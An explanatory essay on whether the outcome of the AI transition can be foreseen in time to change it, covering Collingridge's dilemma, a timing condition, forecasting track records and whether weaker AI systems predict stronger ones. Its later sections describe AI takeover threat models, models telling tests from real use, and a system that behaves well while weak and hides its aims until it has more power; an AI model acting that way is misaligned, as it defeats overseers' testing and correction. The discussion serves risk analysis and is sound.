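# Whether the outcome of the AI transition can be known in time to change it

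## What knowing in time would require

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being a tool within the present economy and politics to reshaping them. It would be driven by transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky defined the term in much this way in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, with the agricultural revolution as a second yardstick. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The test is how much society changes, so a system could pass it without resembling a human mind.

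The AI transition could go well or badly, and people would like to find out which while they can still change the outcome. Whether they can find out in time depends partly on the evidence available and partly on how long they have to act.

An outcome here is the state in which the world settles after the transition. A good outcome leaves people broadly better off and still able to notice and correct their mistakes. A bad one leaves them dead or permanently without a say in their own future, whether AI systems or a small group of people commanding them hold power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines one route to a bad outcome, loss of control, as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It also defines passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that human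 control erodes without any system breaking free of it. A wave of AI-assisted fraud or ten years of high unemployment would be a serious harm, but society could recover from either, so neither is a bad outcome in this sense. A state that nobody can practically reverse, good or bad, is called lock-in.

The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can avert a bad outcome, whether or not anyone has noticed. The window is the time left before that moment. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return is the date to worry about, and that it may fall well before any takeover. In one of his scenarios, the window closes while AI is still weak at almost everything except persuasion, because public debate has become so tribal that nobody can get AI projects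 or governments to take the danger seriously.

People might also lose their influence over the future gradually, over several years. Some people therefore doubt that anyone could ever identify a point of no return, even in hindsight. They are right that "point" is a simplification, but each particular correction still has its own deadline. A treaty that limits the training of the largest models, for example, would work if governments made it early enough and would fail if they made it too late. It becomes too late to change the outcome when the last deadline for a sufficient correction has passed.

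### Collingridge's dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described this difficulty before modern AI, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) explains, he began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms: people must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. These conditions are seldom met at the same time. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." He added that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

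Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but no one could have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Seventy years later everyone could see the damage, but by then much else depended on the car. He called this dependence entrenchment, meaning that changing one developed technology requires changing many others. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a review of his work by Genus and Stirling, describes further obstacles that he identified and that later writers tend to leave out. Competition between firms or countries can narrow the debate to who will get furthest along one path, so that nobody looks at other paths. Experts with a stake in the technology shield it from criticism. Large-scale technologies are also slow to correct because they have long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised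 infrastructure. AI data centres seem to fit this description, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in them.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. He did not think better forecasting would help. Croy makes a good objection to this advice. Flexibility costs money and sometimes slows things down, and a person who can predict nothing about the coming harms can't tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have worked out how much monitoring air pollution was worth, for the same reason that nobody foresaw the pollution. Croy's answer is that foresight comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not predict everything that would follow from the electric car, but they could predict a lot more than their great-grandparents could about the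 petrol car.

Experience since 1980 supports Croy's view. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but much less disabling than its starkest form suggests. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later, and the cleanup more or less kept pace. In other cases, strict control made up for poor knowledge. Engineers could not calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail, so they built in many layers of protection. When biologists first learned to recombine DNA in the early 1970s, experts disagreed about whether the experiments might cause a catastrophe, and the research stopped under a moratorium while they assessed the danger.

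The record gives fair grounds for expecting societies to bring the recoverable harms of AI under control, though late and untidily, but much weaker grounds for expecting this of bad outcomes in the sense defined above. According to the article, letting controls lag and then catch up is a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible step along the way, and a point of no return is an irreversible step. The article also places AI in its most troublesome class of technologies, those so diffuse and loosely defined that regulators struggle to say what they are regulating, and whose risks depend heavily on what people decide to do with them.

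### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues restate Collingridge's problem for AI policy as the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can act early on thin evidence and risk adopting useless or harmful measures, or they can wait for stronger evidence and leave society exposed in the meantime.

Collingridge described the early stage as a time of easy control and poor knowledge. The restatement by Bengio and colleagues adds that early action can itself do damage, because a bad rule can become entrenched just as a bad technology can. As an example of a rule becoming outdated, they point to current governance schemes that decide which models need extra precautions by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

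Evidence about AI arrives slowly for several reasons, according to the same paper. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves afterwards, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Companies keep much of what they know about their systems private. Data on how often AI causes harm, and how badly, remain patchy for most risks. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, but a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

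The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released on 1 July 2026, warns more sharply that once the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, added that capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the agreement between the two bodies is not fully independent.

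"Too late" is also a stronger claim than Collingridge's. He wrote that control becomes expensive and slow. A society can bear the expense and delay, but it cannot change the outcome after a point of no return. Whether controlling AI becomes expensive and slow or impossible depends on how long several things take, which are easier to assess separately.

### The timing condition

Let S be the time from today until a clear signal appears, meaning evidence strong enough to move most decision-makers and not only those who were worried already. Let A be the time they then need to agree on what the signal means and what it calls for. Let R be the time they need to act, counted until the measures take effect. If W is the window, knowledge arrives in time only when

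S + A + R < W.

Suppose the outcome can be changed only within the first 18 months. A clear signal appears at month 6, decision-makers take 4 months to agree on what it means, and they need 12 more to act. They finish at month 22, which is 4 months too late.

In the example, the signal arrives at month 6, which is too late, though an observer could reasonably think there was time to spare because a full year of the window remains. The response takes 16 months from the signal, so the signal had to come before month 2 to be useful. Even with instant agreement, the action would still finish too late, because it takes 12 months and the window closes at month 18. Somebody would have to shorten the action or obtain the signal sooner.

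In practice nobody knows W, the length of the window. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is equally likely to be any length between 12 and 36 months. A response completed at month 22 then has a (36 − 22)/24, or about 58 per cent, chance of coming in time, and each month saved on the signal, the agreement or the action adds roughly 4 percentage points. With such an uncertain deadline, speed is valuable at any point in that range, even for people who think they are probably early enough.

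Real values for A and R are not encouraging. Judging by what Bengio and colleagues write about legislation, twelve months from agreement to effect would be quick for a major law. Agreement between countries can take longer than the evidence seems to warrant. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #82* reports that Australia's prime minister told the UN General Assembly that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government agency in June. In the month of the announcement, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, but made no agreement about slowing development. The delay between June and the announcement also counts, because most decision-makers cannot act on a signal that few people have seen.

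All of these quantities can change. Governments and companies can shorten A by making an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified measure if a specified finding appears. They can shorten R by drafting the law or building the technical controls before they need them. A modest early measure might lengthen W. The quantities also affect one another. Faster progress in AI could produce a clear signal earlier but also close the window sooner, and whether that helps depends on whether the signal or the closing of the window moves further. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, since a measure can arrive in time and still fail to work.

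### What the signal would be about

"Knowing how AI will turn out" can mean three different things, and evidence for one may be almost useless for the others.

A person might know when particular capabilities will arrive. Forecasters try to predict this, but the range of plausible answers is wide. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. An accurate date would help people estimate how long they have to change the outcome, but they still wouldn't know whether anything bad would happen on that date.

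A person might learn whether a given system is safe by testing it, studying its inner workings and examining its record in use. This evidence can be detailed and quick to obtain, which makes it attractive as early warning. But it applies to one system under certain conditions, and next year's system will need its own assessment.

Or a person might know how society ends up. Most people want to know this, but it has the least direct evidence. It depends on who deploys the systems, what they use them for, and how everyone else responds. Even if every AI system in the world did exactly what its owner wanted, the transition could still end with a few owners permanently in charge. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies a general pattern in which knowledge is weakest when the harm arises from people's reactions to a technology, since many of those reactions come only after the technology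 is in use.

Confusing these leads to bad inferences. In 1908 an engineer could have tested a car's brakes thoroughly and learned nothing about lead in city air. People make the same mistake when they read a passed safety test as good news about the fate of society, or treat a correct forecast of AI capabilities as proof that the forecaster understands where those capabilities will lead.

The four main answers to whether knowledge can come in time differ largely in what they assume about S and W. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, hold that clear signals will come too late, if they come at all. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and others expect earlier, weaker systems to provide usable warnings about later ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists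 at Princeton, think change will be slow enough for institutions to correct mistakes as they appear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that people will learn most by getting close to the most powerful systems and pausing before the last step.

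## How well forecasters have predicted AI and its effects

A reliable forecast would remove most of the timing problem. If people could work out today where the AI transition is heading, they could use all the available time to agree on a response and carry it out. Forecasters have been trying to do this for years, and enough of their predictions have come due for others to score them. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the attempt is hopeless whatever the scores are.

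### Arguments of principle

The best-known argument against prediction comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because a person who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history so far as it depends on new knowledge. By this argument, the outcome of the AI transition looks especially hard to predict, since it depends on discoveries that nobody has yet made about how to build AI systems and control them.

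Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but it does much less to rule out knowing that a discovery is coming. Someone can give sensible odds that a famous conjecture will be proved by 2030 without any idea how the proof will go. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on this distinction in 1983. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he was more confident that machines would one day transform human life beyond recognition than he was about any technical route to that outcome, and he thought the route unimportant.

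Forecasters who don't know how a change will come about have little to go on except trends, which can mislead. The American historian Henry Adams noticed early in the twentieth century that coal extraction kept doubling. He inferred a general law of acceleration, extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about history, such as how long a trend can last, and that technical knowledge settles less of this disagreement than politicians assume. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers in the world, has attributed his worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed".

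Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. An AI transition has never happened before, so a forecaster has to choose an analogy, and the forecast depends mostly on that choice. Choosing a base rate is hard even for much smaller questions. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven "Millennium Prize" problems. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland tells Matt Reynolds how he tried to work out how often one gets solved. Mathematicians had solved one in the 25 years since the prize began. But the problems were on average about a century old by his reckoning, and counting from when they were first posed makes the rate about four times lower. Neither rate is much use for predicting how often mathematicians will solve one with AI to help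 them.

Forecasts can also change what they forecast. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the legend in which a prophecy brings about the death it foretold. A prediction of disaster may prompt people to prevent it, while a prediction that powerful AI is inevitable may speed up its development because, as Fisher and Severini point out, people who believe the prediction feel pressure to build it first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, complained that even scenarios written as warnings serve as marketing for AI companies, since a company that seems about to change the world can raise enormous sums.

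Careful forecasters get around this problem by making their predictions conditional. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano helped invent a standard method for training language models and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His estimate avoids the Oedipus effect because it makes no claim about what happens if people slow down. It is also hard to score, because if people do slow down, nobody will find out whether he was right.

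These arguments are reasons to expect long-range forecasts about society to be poor, but short-range forecasts of things people have measured for a while could still be decent.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests on world politics. They answered 172 questions, with horizons from a couple of years to the end of the century, and tried to change one another's minds.

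By the second half of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
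| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' scores about 0.84.

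One result like this proves little, since an event given a 2.3 per cent chance should still happen about one time in 43. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but weaker than four independent misses would be, because all four resulted from the rapid improvement of language models.

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters underestimated how well AI models would do on a test but overestimated how quickly firms would build expensive equipment and bring down its costs, so they weren't simply cautious about technology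 in general.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

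### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members for forecasts every month. Its members include 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one (LEAP, 2025). The median for 2030 was 20.4 per cent among experts and 20.5 per cent among superforecasters. The experts' median for 2040 was 60 per cent.

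Solutions to the problems began to appear about a year later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An angry dispute over credit followed, which Live Science covered in *'Predatory behavior'*. On 20 November, two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, announced a stronger result on the same problem. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day.

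Hardly anyone expected AI to help prove the Riemann Hypothesis so soon, even shortly before it happened. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. The leading mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that humans and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

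The panel's question is still open because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The institute's rules require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland had read these rules and therefore gave a probability of 2 per cent for 2027, 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040. For the institute to recognise a solution by the end of 2030, somebody must publish it by the end of 2028 in a form the institute accepts. Globes' *Who Will Get the Prize for Solving the Riemann Hypothesis, the Mathematician or the AI?* (2026, in Hebrew) reported in early December that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge qualified for the prize money, because its rules date from before such AI existed.

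If the answer for 2030 is yes, the panel's forecast of 20 per cent will have a Brier score of about 0.63, and Mayland's 40 per cent will have a score of 0.36. As Mayland suggested, some of the panel's doubt may have been about the institute's pace rather than about AI, and no one can now separate the two. But the mathematics came about four years before the deadline, and on more than one problem, so 20 per cent seems clearly too low.

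Small differences in wording matter a great deal in these forecasts. A question that sounds almost the same on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 people. It requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so Alpöge's collaboration with Claude would not settle it. The expert panel's figure of 23 per cent for "rapid progress" by 2030 was the share of panellists whom the respondents expected to pick that scenario, but many readers took it for the probability that the scenario would happen. The institute corrected its account in *Introducing LEAP* after a reader found the mistake.

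Forecasting can still be useful despite these problems, but they make forecasts hard to use as warnings. A minister who waited for the question to resolve would not learn until 2029 or 2030 about something that happened in 2026.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast of the whole transition is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It described month by month how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. The group included many numbers so that others could check the forecast.

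*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the group's assessment of its own scenario. It found that progress on the quantitative predictions was, overall, about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. Yearly revenue at the leading company was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, including one that personal-assistant agents would impress in demonstrations but win few regular users.

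The 0.65 depends partly on how the group averaged its fifteen numbers. Seven of them concerned computing power, so the group averaged within categories first. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The 0.65 also depends on which curve is used for the length of programming task that AI can complete, because the group had published a faulty graph. Progress was at 0.66 of the pace on the faulty curve and 1.04 of the pace on the curve that the group's model had actually produced.

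The predicted dates moved later and then earlier again. In November 2025 Marcus announced that the doomsday had "officially been postponed", because Kokotajlo now expected it later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reported little change and somewhat more confidence.

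METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four people into Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

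Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that had been less than 4 per cent. They all now expected that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027.

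Others who follow AI closely read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat under one half. His earlier *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* had argued that nobody should have been so surprised, because the companies had been describing the speed-up for months and, six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated it at 1.5 times or more. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the whole method overshoots. He used internal figures from OpenAI and Google on real work, which is messier than a test. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete in that work with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

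An outsider can't easily decide between them. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's public report, saying it would help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). One sceptic replied that the report was missing too much, and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate badly needed more concrete evidence. The forecasts fell well short of a clear signal, frightening people who already took the danger seriously and winning over only a few doubters.

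For the timing condition, the size of the revisions matters as much as their direction. Eli Lifland moved his median date for a fully automated researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of one report. A three-year error would span the whole window for changing the outcome if that window is only a few years long.

### Capabilities and consequences

Trends in AI capabilities have been easier to predict than how people will respond to them. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year sketch of the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, describes it as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. The sketch was wrong about AI propaganda and about when the United States would restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

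The predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have had similarly mixed results. A two-year scorecard of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum finds that AI agents had become strong programmers by 2026, as he predicted. The American government had not begun the national AI project he expected by 2027 or 2028, though it still had time. Revenue was perhaps $60 billion a year on the most generous count, well below the figure of about $100 billion he had sketched.

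The gap between ability and use also appears in ordinary commerce. Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, report Cotra's explanation that tests are clean and self-contained while real work is messy, so high scores overstate what a system will do in an office. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI tools. A later METR trial suggested the opposite, but problems with its method limit confidence in the result. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) notes that coding agents advanced quickly while shoppers showed little interest in letting AI buy things for them.

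Forecasters do tolerably well with quantities that are recorded regularly and have been rising steadily, even social ones such as revenue. *AI 2027* got revenue about right, though forecasters in a separate survey underestimated AI companies' revenues by half. Forecasters do badly when the answer depends on a law, an election or a change in public mood.

Mayland used a simple method to forecast the growth of driverless taxis. They made 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and he assumed that share would double every year, reaching about 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. The expert median for 2027 was 7.3 per cent. He suspects that the experts focused on progress in AI and gave too little weight to the regulatory approval and manufacturing that a taxi fleet needs. He worried that one bad accident could stop growth for a year and make his own forecasts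 too high.

Tetlock's older research on politics supports the same caution. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers roughly 28,000 forecasts that 284 experts made over two decades. On average, the experts barely beat chance and did worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock and his colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Both matters change slowly, and the forecasts looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders. Accuracy declined as forecasts looked further ahead, and it declined faster for borders.

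Some political questions are predictable decades ahead, but they tend to concern programmes that take years to build and that most countries never start. The AI transition is fast, and its outcome depends on how governments and firms react to systems that do not yet exist. The expert panel has made checkable forecasts of some of the transition's social effects. Its median expert expects that by 2030 AI will assist in 18 per cent of American working hours, about four times the 2025 level, and give daily companionship to 15 per cent of adults, about two and a half times the 2025 level. Scoring these forecasts will be useful, but both could prove exactly right whether the world is heading for a good outcome or a bad one.

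The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Such self-grading is more honest than most commentary, but it is hard to learn much from the results. The predictions are listed without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether they were bold or easy.

### Why evidence has not closed the gap

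If good short-range forecasters agreed about the long-range danger, everyone else could rely on their opinion. The 2022 tournament was meant partly to test whether they did, but short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. On the whole, the most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the least accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more direct method in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

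Neither side changed its forecast much during the study. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close about 5 per cent of the gap between their forecasts, or 1 percentage point out of 20.

Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose a sceptic would raise their estimate to 10 per cent if a certain alarming finding appeared by 2030. The chance of the finding followed by catastrophe can't exceed the chance of catastrophe overall. So

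(chance of the finding) × 10% ≤ 0.12%,

and the sceptic must now give the finding at most a 1.2 per cent chance. Any finding that they consider reasonably likely can hardly alarm them, or they would be more alarmed already. The concerned group can fairly reply that a few quiet years say little about systems that companies will build in the 2040s. Both sides can be quite consistent and still expect to disagree in 2030.

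The study also found that the two groups' views were closer over the long term. The sceptics gave AI a 30 per cent chance of causing extinction or a collapse in population or well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave it a 40 per cent chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things might go wrong. This does little to help anyone who hoped to find out by 2030, because a government would need to know the timing.

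### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as saying in 2024, "The whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers use past frequencies, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from a theory of how asteroids move, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The remaining method is a forecaster's judgement, which people trust when the forecaster has a track record.

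Building a track record on rare events is almost impossible. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to disasters whose true chance is 1 in 10,000, their expected Brier score on each question is only about 0.0001 worse than a perfect forecaster's. Detecting the error with reasonable confidence would take something like 300 similar, independent questions on which no disaster happened, and there are not that many AI transitions to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should stay noncommittal and avoid costly restrictions based on speculative estimates.

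In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on shorter-range questions gave little help in deciding whose long-range estimates to trust. In the institute's later study of 22 people, two thoughtful groups gave estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 that differed by a factor of about 170.

The usual reply, from decision theory, is that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. As an invented example, suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the measure is worth p × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or p × $1 trillion. This is more than the measure costs if p is above 1 per cent, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though p were lower.

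This reply correctly shows that decision-makers can't avoid the question, but it doesn't show that anyone has a good answer. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to worry that a made-up number can lend false authority to a policy its supporters already wanted. But even bad estimates can help show which decisions depend on them. With the same invented figures, the sceptics' 0.12 per cent justifies spending up to $1.2 billion on the measure and the concerned group's 20 per cent justifies up to $200 billion, so the two groups have no reason to disagree about the measure if it costs less than $1.2 billion.

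Giving forecasters better information would probably also require little sacrifice. Cotra would like AI companies to publish their internal models' highest test scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, rather than when they launch a product. Companies would lose some secrecy, but outsiders would no longer have to wait for a report like METR's to learn that the trend they were extending had changed a year earlier.

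## Whether today's systems show how later ones will behave

If AI companies published their test scores on a fixed schedule, outsiders would find out sooner what today's systems can do, but they would still have to work out what the scores imply about later systems. A system that could permanently take control of the future from humans would probably have to be more capable than today's, and by the time anyone can study it, it may be too late to change the outcome. People who hope to learn in time therefore have to learn from weaker systems. This works only if the later system resembles the weaker ones in the ways that matter, and if tests of the weaker ones accurately show how they behave.

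### The threshold argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think evidence from weaker AI systems could fail just when people need it. They argue this in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and on its companion website. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, with no special module for engineering. It evolved through small, steady changes, yet only humans went to the Moon. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* adds that someone looking only at the brains would have had trouble saying where the threshold for such abilities was.

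They also compare intelligence to nuclear fission, where a small change in a cause can have a huge effect. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. One split then leads to about kⁿ splits in the nth round. With k = 0.99, the figure for round 1,000 is about 0.00004, so the reaction has died out. If k is only 2 per cent higher, at 1.01, the figure is about 21,000 and still growing.

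AI may have a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction, at the point where systems can build better systems, which build better ones in turn. The threshold could also depend on something less obvious, such as long-term memory. A physicist can measure k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, and knows that the reaction sustains itself once k reaches 1. Nobody has a number like that for AI, because nobody knows what took human ancestors past a similar threshold in intelligence.

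Yudkowsky and Soares's main conclusion is that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, whether it arrived quickly or slowly. They don't rely on a threshold for this, but they use one to argue against waiting. They illustrate it with a joke that our ancestors spent millions of years on the first half of the journey to the Moon and two days on the second.

A threshold matters most if mistakes beyond it are fatal. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, and the first critical try is the first time anyone runs a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. When a weaker system misbehaves, its makers can switch it off, look for the cause and train it again. Nobody could do this if a system beyond the threshold misbehaved, so methods developed on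 weaker systems would have to work on it the first time.

More careful testing doesn't remove the difference between a system too weak to seize control and one that could succeed. A clever enough system would know that an attempt would fail while it was weak, so it might behave well until it had more power. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), after the king who must decide how much power to give his daughters by watching how they behave while he still holds it. He adds that today's systems may be too weak to show the behaviour researchers most want to study, such as skilful deception, just as mice are imperfect substitutes for human patients.

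*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another essay by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells the story of OceanGate, which took paying customers to see the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Critics said the hull would eventually fail. The company answered that the acoustic sensors and strain gauges it had fitted to the hull would give warning of a failure. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. On 15 July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the hull's strain. Nobody at the company recognised it as an emergency. The submersible made several more deep dives without trouble before it imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard.

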